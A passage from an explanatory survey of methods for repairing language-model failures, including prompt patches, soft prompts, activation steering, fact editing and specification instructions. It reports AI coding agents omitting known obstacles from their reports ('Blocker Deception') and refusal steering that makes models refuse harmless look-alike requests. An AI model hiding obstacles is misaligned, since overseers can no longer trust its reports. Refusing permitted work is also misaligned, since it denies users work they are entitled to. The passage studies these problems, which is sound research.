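|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp-Colloquial, accuracy | 89.1 | 91.9 | 93.2 |
| Its control set, accuracy | 100.0 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| Yelp reviews that mention stars, accuracy | 93.1 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Clothing reviews, accuracy | 89.6 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| Spouse-FewRel, F1 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 72.9 |

The rules in code corrected some of the errors on slang but introduced errors on the control set, while the language patches did not affect the control set. The gain on clothing reviews is only about 15 out of 2,919 and may be due to chance.

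A stricter test used reviews that praise the food and criticise the service, or the reverse. The patches were instructions to judge the review by one of the two. The patched model gave the requested label in 79.6% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the original model. When a patch's condition was false, 99.4% of the model's predictions stayed the same.

The gate worked less well on Spouse-FewRel. Seven patches together raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of them lowered it when used alone, one to 49.4. The gate gave many false conditions a high probability, but it often still ranked the right patch first, so these mistakes did less harm when that patch was available. Murty and colleagues found that the chosen patch's condition was true for only 42.9% of the predictions that the patches changed.

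The patches compete for each input, so deleting one passes its inputs to the next-best patch, which may be wrong for them. This weakens the claim that developers can add and remove such patches freely. A developer who deletes a patch should therefore retest the others.

### How many labelled examples a patch is worth

Murty and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on between 2 and 128 labelled examples to see how many it needed to match the patches. On the reviews that mention stars and on Spouse-FewRel, it needed more than 100. On Yelp-Colloquial it needed only 16, but accuracy on the control set then fell considerably as they added examples, and the size of the drop varied widely between runs. The model had probably learned that "bomb" is a positive word.

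The comparison somewhat favors the patches. The fine-tuning examples for Yelp-Colloquial came only from the slang reviews, and adding a few sentences about real bombs might have prevented the damage, as AdaTest's later rounds did for other one-sided repairs. The count of examples also leaves out the work of writing templates for the one-time training. That work is worthwhile only if the developer later writes many patches.

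The gate has to check every patch against every input, so running time grows in proportion to the number of patches. A fast search could first pick out a few likely candidates, but it might miss the right one. The system also applies only one patch per input, so it can't combine "caviar is a kind of food" with a second patch about food. The templates limit what the patches can express. For example, Murty and colleagues expect poor results for a patch that requires counting, because the training included no patches of that kind.

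### Learned soft prompts

Larger models can follow a written correction in the prompt without a trained gate, but a developer can also train a patch instead of writing one. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained 50 embeddings that don't correspond to any real words and placed them in front of every input. For Llama-2-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800, about 0.003% of the number of weights in the model. A company could send customers the patch as a file of under 5 megabytes, while the model takes up 13 gigabytes.

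The training needs a second, safer model, but only its answers and not its weights. In the first stage, the patch learns to make the original model imitate those answers. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and an unsafe one from the original. Let a be the change that the patch makes to the log-probability of the safe answer, and b the change for the unsafe one. The loss is

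−log σ(β(a − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

A patch that changes nothing has a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1, as in most of the experiments, a patch that raises the safe answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the unsafe one's by 5 has a loss of 0.31. Arif and colleagues found that the first stage alone left the model nearly as toxic as before, and the second alone made its text much less fluent.

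They measured toxicity by collecting 25 continuations of each prompt and counting the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For Llama-2-7B, the toxicity patch reduced the share of such prompts from 99.2% to 12.5%, while a written instruction to generate safe responses reduced it only to 83.1%. The size of the patch's effect is uncertain because another experiment with it on the same model gave 43%.

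The patch has no gate, so it can affect inputs that need no correction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the two Llama models lost less than one point. Aya-23, a multilingual model, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. It also had the largest drop in toxicity.

A different patch, trained to make models refuse harmful requests, reduced compliance from about 70% to zero in three models. Arif and colleagues report no test of harmless requests for these models, so the patch could be making them refuse everything. Their patch against gender bias almost eliminated gendered words, but it seems to have done so through another degenerate solution, in which the model gives a stock answer. In the two sample outputs for Vicuna-7B, the patched model gave nearly the same description of someone "very social and outgoing", although one prompt began with a friend who likes the colour grey and the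 other with a friend who likes collecting.

Arif and colleagues describe their patches as composable, but their own results for combinations are poor:

| Patch on Llama-2-7B | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity patch | 43% | 70% |
| Bias patch | 0%, with very repetitive text | 1% |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 60% |
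| Bias patch trained on top of the toxicity patch | 83% | 15% |
| One patch trained on toxicity, then on bias | 58% | 3% |

In the last two rows, half of the second-round training data came from the toxicity task, to limit forgetting. The single patch works best, but it merges the two repairs, so a developer can no longer remove one and keep the other. When the researchers added refusal training as a third stage, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation rose to 85%.

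A LoRA adapter trained on the same data reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the soft prompt. However, it slowed the model by 24%, while the soft prompt slowed it by 2.5%. Merging the adapter into the weights would eliminate the slowdown but make the repair harder to remove.

### Changing the model's activations

A developer with access to a model's internals can leave both its weights and its input alone and change its *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. To make a model refuse more often, researchers compare its activations when it refuses and when it complies. The difference gives a list of numbers r, and adding r to the activations h pushes the model towards refusal:

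h′ = h + αr,

where α sets the strength. The simplest method, known as AST, does this for every input. CAST adds a gate, which compares the activations with a pattern typical of harmful prompts and adds αr only if the match passes a threshold. This resembles the formula of Murty and colleagues with g restricted to 0 or 1. AlphaSteer has no separate gate but calculates a different addition for each prompt, using a matrix designed to give almost zero for harmless ones. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push towards refusal for each prompt, along with a second push that counteracts it when the prompt seems harmless.

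In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely these four methods work. They call the methods activation patching, a term other researchers use for tracing which parts of a model cause an output. They put 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models and, for each model, selected 50 that it had answered with usable harmful information. For each of these failures, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, including ten paraphrases, two translations and several versions with typos or altered punctuation. It also wrote ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five with the same dangerous words. If the original prompt was a request for ways to silence a pistol with household tools, a harmless counterpart might be about quietening a squeaky door with them.

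The table shows averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The harmful prompts include the original failures.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless look-alikes answered | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AST, every input | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 |
| CAST, with a gate | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |

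All four methods also worked on many rewordings of the original harmful prompts, but they made the models refuse more harmless requests. AST made them refuse almost half. The unpatched models refused 30% of the reworded harmful prompts, even though they had answered every original, so some of the failures depended on the exact wording.

General tests can miss this damage. With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, but the share of requests it answered among those that look harmful but aren't fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. Exam questions rarely resemble a request for a weapon, so they probably don't trigger the gate. The gate may be less precise because its harmless training examples were ordinary instructions, few of which sounded dangerous.

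The kind of mistake varied too. On Llama, AlphaSteer rarely refused harmless prompts for containing dangerous words, but often refused ones structured like harmful requests. On the much larger Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion weights, AlphaSteer refused the most harmful prompts and did the most damage, while with AST the model still answered 94.5% of harmless look-alikes. A developer therefore can't choose a method based on results from another model.

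Canesse and colleagues trained each method once per model, on at least 100 prompts. Despite the benchmark's name, they therefore measured one broad repair to each model's refusals, not a separate patch for each failure. They leave to future work the question of how dozens of narrow activation patches would interfere with each other.

### Editing stored facts

Other methods edit a model's weights to change individual facts, such as the name of a country's head of government. *Locate-then-edit* methods such as ROME and MEMIT look for the weights that matter most for a fact and calculate a small change that makes the model give the new answer. These edits are very narrow, but they have no gate, so the edited weights still process every input.

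In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let edited models answer in their own words and found much lower success rates than the nearly perfect ones in earlier work. The table shows their results for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. AlphaEdit is a later method designed to protect unrelated knowledge. SCR stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, without changing the weights.

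| Score, % | Edited fact | Same question reworded | Unrelated questions | Questions that build on the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| ROME, many edits in a row | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, many edits in a row | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR, many facts | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

After editing with AlphaEdit, the model scored 8.0 on the unrelated questions, about half the unedited model's 15.5.

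Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the collapse has a geometric cause. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts them by the same small amount in every direction, the shift is very large relative to the normal variation in the directions that vary least, and repeated edits add to it. Larger relative shifts were associated with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but not consistently for AlphaEdit.

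The usual tests of editing can also miss serious damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits in each of five combinations of model and method. In three of them, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU scores fell to the level of random guessing, while the success rate on the edited facts stayed at 100%. Even a gentle LoRA edit that left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged made the model worse at deciding which documents to believe. Its accuracy on questions about unedited facts fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. This was a stress test, since every question came with a mix of correct, outdated and misleading documents.

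An edit may not even remove the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) searched for weights in the edited layer that ROME and MEMIT edits share. Setting these weights, usually no more than 10% of the layer, to zero made three models prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits that the search hadn't used. They conclude that the edits make later layers attend too strongly to the new answer, which suppresses the old one without erasing it. This could explain why edited models often fail to update related facts, a gap that *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) also reports.

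SCR did better than every weight-editing method that Ren and colleagues tested, and a developer can remove one of its corrections by deleting a line of text. However, the model answers more slowly because it has to search the stored facts and process a longer prompt for each question.

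## Writing the wanted behaviour into the prompt

In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, the most reliable way to correct a model's facts was to keep the corrections as text and put the relevant ones in the prompt. Developers can correct behaviour the same way. For example, they can add the sentence "typos should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment" to a sentiment classifier's prompt instead of training the classifier on misspelt reviews. Luz de Araujo and Roth call such a sentence a *specification instruction*. They had found that models fine-tuned on a test suite overfit to it, and they expected less overfitting from prompts, which don't change the model's weights. They released their study in 2023 and published a revised version in November 2024.

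### How the study worked

One of the two researchers wrote 144 instructions, one for each functionality in HateCheck and the three CheckList suites. All the prompts began with a description of the task. Some also had four solved examples, drawn at random from the general training data so that they revealed nothing about the suite being tested. The repaired prompts added the full list of instructions for that suite, under the words "Follow these rules". A last variant asked the model to give a *rationale* before it answered, stating which instructions applied and why.

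The seven models were five sizes of Google's Flan-T5, the 7-billion-weight chat model Zephyr, and ChatGPT in its version of March 2023.

Luz de Araujo and Roth adapted the held-out tests from BeLUGA to see whether the instructions helped with behaviour they didn't cover. For a test case about typos, they removed the instruction about typos and kept all the others. In a stricter version, they removed every instruction in the same functionality class. If the model does as well as before, its success can't depend on the relevant instruction. Each variation requires only another run of the model, with no training.

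Each model's score, G, is the harmonic mean of its suite score and its score on general data. The table gives averages over all tasks for prompts with solved examples. The study's overall result is in the second column of scores, which is the average of the three columns to its right.

| Model and number of weights | No instructions | Instructions, overall | All present | Relevant one missing | Its class missing |
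|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small, 80 million | 38.28 | 38.17 | 38.11 | 38.19 | 38.22 |
| Flan-T5-Base, 250 million | 56.60 | 55.00 | 55.04 | 55.07 | 54.89 |
| Flan-T5-Large, 780 million | 60.66 | 59.96 | 60.03 | 60.01 | 59.85 |
| Flan-T5-XL, 3 billion | 64.11 | 65.28 | 65.41 | 65.30 | 65.11 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 47.09 | 48.71 | 48.84 | 48.59 | 48.70 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, 11 billion | 64.89 | 66.23 | 66.48 | 66.11 | 66.10 |
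| ChatGPT, undisclosed | 59.62 | 60.91 | 61.18 | 60.50 | 61.06 |

The instructions made the three smallest models slightly worse and improved the four largest by 1.2 to 1.6 points, based on a single run per model. For comparison, adding the four solved examples to ChatGPT's plain task description raised its average from 48.89 to 59.62. Most of that gain came from reading comprehension, where only an exact match counts as correct and the examples show how short an answer should be.

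### Where the gains came from

Hate speech detection counts twice in these averages, because Luz de Araujo and Roth paired HateCheck with two collections of tweets. Splitting the gains by task changes the picture:

| Change in G with all instructions present | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Reading | Hate, smaller tweet collection | Hate, larger tweet collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | −0.30 | −0.29 | +0.68 | +0.38 | +6.04 |
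| Zephyr | −4.77 | −0.59 | +0.69 | +8.66 | +4.72 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | +0.13 | −2.43 | −1.11 | +4.61 | +6.76 |
| ChatGPT | −1.97 | +2.83 | +2.64 | +3.08 | +1.21 |

On the other three tasks, Zephyr and Flan-T5-XXL got worse on average, Flan-T5-XL stayed level, and only ChatGPT improved. The instructions may have helped most with hate speech because people disagree about what counts as hateful, and a model can't guess which definition the annotators used. Whether two questions mean the same thing depends less on the definition used.

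The hate speech scores are also a weak measure of performance on held-out functionalities. Hateful tweets are rare and the models identified them poorly, so the score on general data is low and G stays close to it whatever happens on the suite. If a model scores 30 on the tweets and passes 85% of HateCheck, its G is 2 × 30 × 85 / 115, or 44.3. If removing an instruction lowers the pass rate to 75%, G falls only to 42.9, so a ten-point drop on the suite appears as a gap of 1.5 points. This accounts for part of the close agreement between the last three columns of the first table.

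The tasks with higher scores on general data are more informative. On paraphrases, ChatGPT's gain shrank from 2.83 to 0.71 points when the relevant instruction was missing, so most of the gain depended on that instruction. On reading comprehension, the gain was as large without the relevant instruction as with it. The introduction to the list of rules told the model to extract the answer from the article, and that sentence alone could have raised the exact-match score.

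### Instructions that did harm

To find which behaviours changed most, Luz de Araujo and Roth compared the pass rates of individual functionalities, averaged over all models and prompt variants. These averages include the small models and the prompts that asked for rationales, so they don't show how well the best available prompt performs.

| Instructions added | Largest fall, points | Largest rise, points |
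|---|---|---|
| The full set, compared with none | −37.4, who "he" and "she" refer to | +35.1, irrelevant openings to a question |
| The relevant one, when all the others are present | −1.9, "should worry" and "should not worry" | +10.2, single positive words |
| The whole class, when all other classes are present | −9.8, neutral questions answered "yes" | +7.6, mentions of sexual orientation |
| The rest of the class, when the relevant one is missing | −16.9, neutral questions answered "yes" | +6.6, neutral words in a sentence |

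The largest fall was in the paraphrase suite. One example pairs the question of whether Antonio would reject Tara if they were alone with the question of whether she would reject him. With the plain task description, ChatGPT correctly judged the questions to be different. When given the instructions and asked for a rationale, it cited a rule that the order of the questions doesn't matter and concluded that they were the same.

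The five functionalities that worsened most all concerned negation, antonyms or co-reference (working out who or what a word refers to). Those that improved most concerned neutral sentiment, comparisons stated in a different order, and openings that don't affect the question. This makes sense, because whether "We found this company" counts as neutral is a convention of the task, which one sentence can settle. A model that has trouble with negation already has the information that a verb and its negation differ in meaning, but it needs to apply that information to a particular sentence. A list of rules about antonyms and double negatives gives it more chances to make a mistake. In one case ChatGPT treated "worry" and "not worry" as antonyms, then applied a rule about negated antonyms and answered that they meant the same.

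Prompt length is probably not the cause, although the instructions raised the average from 391 to 1,038 tokens. Across all test inputs, the rank correlation between a prompt's length and the share of models that answered it correctly was −0.02.

#### What asking for rationales did

In these experiments, asking a model for an explanation usually lowered its score rather than helping it find the right rule. With examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's average fell from 60.91 to 50.88 and Zephyr's from 48.71 to 27.63. Flan-T5-XXL's fell from 66.23 to 59.21, although it never produced a real rationale and at most copied out the list.

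Some of ChatGPT's answers, up to 17% on sentiment, ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. Leaving these out improved the scores but didn't close the gap. Luz de Araujo and Roth read 40 rationales and judged 21 correct. Ten others applied a rule that didn't fit the input, such as one about negation when there was none, and five reasoned badly from the right rule. Every correct rationale led to a correct answer, as did 70% of the flawed ones.

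This finding is probably out of date, because ChatGPT and Zephyr, unlike most leading models now, were not trained to reason at length before answering.

#### Instructions written by a model

ChatGPT also wrote a set of instructions, after seeing each functionality's name and a few of its test cases. These averaged 37 words, compared with 10 for the handwritten ones, and most models did worse with them. Flan-T5-XL's overall score fell to 62.32, below its score without instructions. ChatGPT itself did slightly better with its own set, at 61.22.

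Luz de Araujo and Roth rated most of the generated instructions correct or acceptable, but at least one of those ratings seems generous. The suite treats "Is Susan a lawyer?" and "Is Susan a good lawyer?" as different questions. Under ChatGPT's rule, an added adjective leaves the meaning unchanged as long as the job title keeps its basic meaning, so the two questions would seem to be equivalent. Developers who use model-written instructions should at least read them first.

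### Did the behaviour generalise, or did the instruction do little?

Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked the functionalities by how much the full set of instructions changed their pass rates, then ranked them again with each functionality's own instruction left out. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.89, where 1 means complete agreement, so about 94% of pairs of functionalities came in the same order both times. When the instructions for each functionality's whole class were left out, the correlation was still 0.85.

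They take this as good news, since the improvements extend to functionalities that the prompt doesn't cover. But the numbers would be the same if the relevant instruction had little effect. They acknowledge this when they write that the set of instructions as a whole matters more than even the most relevant one.

The largest changes in the table above suggest that the models were not picking out the relevant instruction and following it. Adding the full set of instructions changed scores on some functionalities by more than 35 points in either direction, while adding the relevant instruction to the rest never changed a score by more than about 10. If the models had been following that instruction, leaving it out should have made a bigger difference.

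Overlap between instructions explains some of this. The handwritten list has identical sentences for one typo and for two typos, so removing one leaves the other. Overlap can't explain everything, because removing a whole class, including duplicates, also made little difference.

Still, single instructions clearly had an effect in some cases. Without the instruction about positive words, ChatGPT applied the neighbouring rule about neutral words to "perfect" and called it neutral. For neutral questions, such as "Do I think this is an Indian airline? Yes", the suite's label is neutral, but another instruction in the same class states that "yes" affirms the sentiment of the question, and ChatGPT labelled the sentence positive. Prompting with that class's instructions minus the one for neutral questions lowered the pass rate by 16.9 points, and putting that instruction back recovered about 7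 of them. The average effect of an instruction can therefore be small partly because some instructions correct errors that others cause.

A few further tests would separate the two readings:

- Put the relevant instruction in the prompt alone. If the pass rate rises as much as with the full set, the instruction works and the others merely duplicate it.
- Replace the list with one of the same length about a different task. Any gain that remains comes from the format of the prompt and can't be generalisation from the rules.
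- Reverse an instruction, for example by stating that typos make a review negative. A model that reads and applies its instructions should change its answers.
- Report separately on functionalities that the model failed at first, because those it already passed can't show a benefit.

Later studies use controls of this kind. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in office work, places the same rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document. For example, the rule may require two signatures for a payment when the payment tool shows only one. A third version omits the rule, and its circumstances allow the payment. An agent that refuses to pay in all three versions is merely cautious, so its refusals in the first two are not evidence that it followed the rule.

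*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) suggests that single instructions can matter a good deal when people choose them for a purpose. It examined rules that programmers write for AI coding tools. Compliance rose by an average of 23 percentage points for 160 rules whose effects were visible in the project's files, and by about 20 points for a random sample of 30 other rules. Programmers presumably write such rules when a tool's default differs from what they want, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. By contrast, many of the 144 specification instructions only restate what a competent reader would do anyway.

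### Comparison with fine-tuning

BeLUGA's fine-tuned models passed nearly every test of a functionality they had trained on, whereas the prompted models gained very little on the functionalities their instructions described. The prompted models also lost much less when the relevant instruction was missing. This comparison is not controlled, so it does not establish that prompts generalise better. BeLUGA used BERT, while the prompting study used larger models that had already learned to follow instructions. A small gain on the described functionalities also limits how much larger it can be than the gain on held-out ones.

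*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of the two methods. Large pre-trained models received the same information either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, then answered questions that required them to go beyond it. A typical difficulty is reversal, such as working out that Tom is Ann's son after learning that Ann is Tom's mother. Overall, the models could generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt. There were exceptions, and fine-tuned models managed reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge.

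*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning with learning from examples in the prompt. It used artificial languages defined by formal grammars, so that the models couldn't rely on anything they had read before. Fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the same distribution as the examples, but the two methods did equally well on strings from a different distribution. Learning from the prompt was also more fragile, because results changed with the symbols used to write the language even when the grammar stayed the same.

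Neither study found a general advantage for fine-tuning outside the training distribution, which fits the pattern in the uncontrolled comparison. But both studies used prompts containing facts or examples. A developer with a failing functionality has to choose between writing a general rule in the prompt and fine-tuning on cases of that rule, and neither study compared these two repairs. A comparison would need to use the same model and test suite for both, and hold out the same functionalities from each.

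### How many instructions a model can follow

If developers add a sentence to the prompt for every failure, the list soon becomes long. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured the effect of longer lists with the simplest rules he could devise. Each rule replaces one word with another in meaningless text, so a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got 95% of replacements right with about 37 or 38 rules, but could manage only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

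Following each rule 95% of the time is less impressive when an answer has to satisfy all the rules. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. At 95% per rule, this is 14% for 38 rules and under 2% for 80. Even at 99% per rule, fewer than half the answers would satisfy all 80 rules.

Real tests give similar results. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote essays under 10 to 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost every essay broke at least one. Kutomanov also reviews IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. These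 limits will be different for newer models, but a developer still can't assume that a rule which works alone will work when it is one of a hundred.

Specification instructions are easier in one respect, because only one or two apply to a given review or question, while an essay has to satisfy every rule at once. The model's main difficulty is finding the ones that apply. ChatGPT named the right instruction more often than chance in all four suites, but this was only weakly related to answering correctly, so finding the right instruction is apparently not enough.

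Models also follow instructions less accurately in long conversations. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, their accuracy had fallen by more than 11% by the fiftieth turn when they had a single constraint to follow, and by more than 38% when they had several. In another, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22 percentage points.

Using a second language model to check whether a model followed its instructions can hide failures. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once. With ten, a judge model accepted 65.7% of the answers as satisfying all of them, while a program that checked the same requirements accepted 21.3%. The judge, like the model it checks, may have trouble with long lists. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had judge models check whether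 a rule from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, had been broken. The judges found fewer violations of a rule when given all 57 rules together than when given that rule alone. A developer who checks a repaired prompt should therefore have the judge check one rule at a time.

### Position and conflicts

Developers usually train chat models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages. This settles some conflicts between a specification and a user's request, but not conflicts between two instructions in the same list, such as the pair about questions answered "yes", because both have the same priority. Luz de Araujo and Roth only instructed the model in their prompts to follow the rules. A developer can write an exception into the more general rule, but first has to find the conflict by rerunning the whole suite after each addition.

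An instruction can also conflict with what the model already does well, as Wang and Song's definition of hate speech did for statements about immigrants.

The effect of an instruction's position is hard to predict. *Prompt Design at Scale* tested the same block of 160 rules in the system prompt and in the user's message. Moving it to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini Flash began to lose track of the rules at about 82 rules in the system prompt, but at about 46 in the user's message.

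Position can matter within a document too. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) moved one rule in a technical specification into the table row it concerned, without changing its wording. Average compliance by two models rose from 23% to 42%. Nearly all of the increase came from one model; the other complied at most 6% of the time wherever the rule was. Stating the rule in both places worked less well than stating it only in the table row. Repeating requirements in a conversation did help, but the repetition also moved them to the end, close to where the answer began.

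### Instructions in a released product

OpenAI used this kind of repair when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Both models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports, according to the company's overview, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). For instance, a coding agent might be unable to find a file and hand in its work without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the problem as "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

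This method suits the failure well because the model can already detect the obstacle and mention it, so an instruction only has to change what it reports. Editing a prompt is also much faster than training a new version. However, the instructions are part of Codex, not the model, so a company that runs GPT-6.2 with its own prompt would have to add similar ones and test them. The tests would preferably include tasks where nothing went wrong, in case the agent begins to report obstacles that never existed.

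Developers also need to review their instructions when the model changes. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that Astra writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old prompts that ask for concise answers. An instruction that made a wordy model concise could make its successor too brief. Developers who keep the test cases that led them to add each instruction can check whether they still need it.

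### Training a specification into the weights

A developer who wants the behaviour without the prompt can use the prompt to produce training data. In *context distillation*, the model first answers a set of inputs with the specification in its prompt, and the developer then trains it to give the same answers without the specification. The loss is the one BeLUGA uses for invariance tests, except that it compares the new model's prediction without the specification to the original model's prediction when the specification is in the prompt. Suppose a sentence is either neutral or positive, and the specification raises the original model's probability of "neutral" from 0.3 to 0.9. The loss starts at 1.12 and falls to its minimum of 0.33 when the new model also reaches 0.9.

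Context distillation is close to the reverse of inoculation prompting. The instruction is in the prompt when the answers are generated but not when the model is trained on them, so the model can only match them by changing its default behaviour.

The method trains the model to reproduce whatever it does when given the specification, including its mistakes. If ChatGPT had gone through this training with the paraphrase rules, it would have learned to confuse "he would reject her" with "she would reject him" even when the rules weren't in the prompt. The developer should therefore run the suite on the prompted model first, and filter or correct its answers before training on them. Similarly, in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained on the rewritten versions.

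Lampinen and Chaudhry found that models often drew more conclusions from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on it. They therefore had a model write out those conclusions and added them to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation. For a specification, the equivalent would be to train on the rule's consequences in many situations as well as on the rule. Experiments on Claude by Kutasov and colleagues give some support to this approach, since examples in which the AI reasoned about its values reduced misbehaviour far more than examples of good conduct alone.

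Other training methods leave the specification in the prompt and make the model better at following it. AdvancedIF, which Kutomanov also reviews, collected conversations with up to 20 written criteria each and rewarded a model only for answers that met all of them. This raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points. Developers can then change the specification by editing the prompt, without the further training that each change to a specification in the weights requires.

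## Who can repair a model, and at what cost

Anyone who can use a model can repair it by adding a sentence to its prompt, but most other repairs need more access. The company that trained the model controls its training data, rewards and weights. Someone who has downloaded an open model has the weights, but usually not the training data. A customer of a private model, such as GPT-6.2, only sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back.

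| Repair | Developer | Holder of open weights | Customer of a private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause from the original training | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Return to an earlier version | Yes | Yes, with a saved copy | While the developer still runs it |
| Fine-tune the weights or train an adapter | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer offers it |
| Use inoculation prompting | Yes | In their own fine-tuning | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning |
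| Add soft prompts, change activations or edit facts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add instructions to the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put rules in code around the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Normally, only the developer can remove the cause of a failure if it lies in the model's original training. OpenAI has described two cases in which it did this, and in both it needed a quicker repair first.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

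Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company found the cause. No test score had fallen, but users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the search. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

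The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for the one called "Nerdy" asked for a playful mentor who avoids self-seriousness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

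The prompt could explain some of this, but mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Staff used Codex to go through the model's attempts during reinforcement learning and compare those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with attempts at the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the attempts that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Because each comparison was within one task, the result can't simply reflect a few tasks about fantasy games.

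This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which left the goblins in other conversations unexplained. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion either way. The same proportional rise can still produce very different amounts. For example, if mentions double from 8 to 16 per thousand answers with the prompt, and from 0.1 to 0.2 without it, few people will notice the second increase.

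The spread fits the usual explanation of inoculation prompting, in which training changes a model's default behaviour less when the prompt already brings out the trait. The Nerdy prompt called for playfulness but didn't mention goblins, so the model had to learn to mention them from the reward, and this carried over to other prompts.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made the model mention creatures more often, and some of those answers were then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the behavior. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. They also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

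In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI therefore instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about goblins, the other listed animals or creatures in general "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* cites an Ars Technica report that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. Users can remove this patch with a command OpenAI published that starts Codex without the lines about goblins.

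The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but indirect. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without that reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. It also gives no figures for how well the instruction worked.

### The GPT-4o rollback

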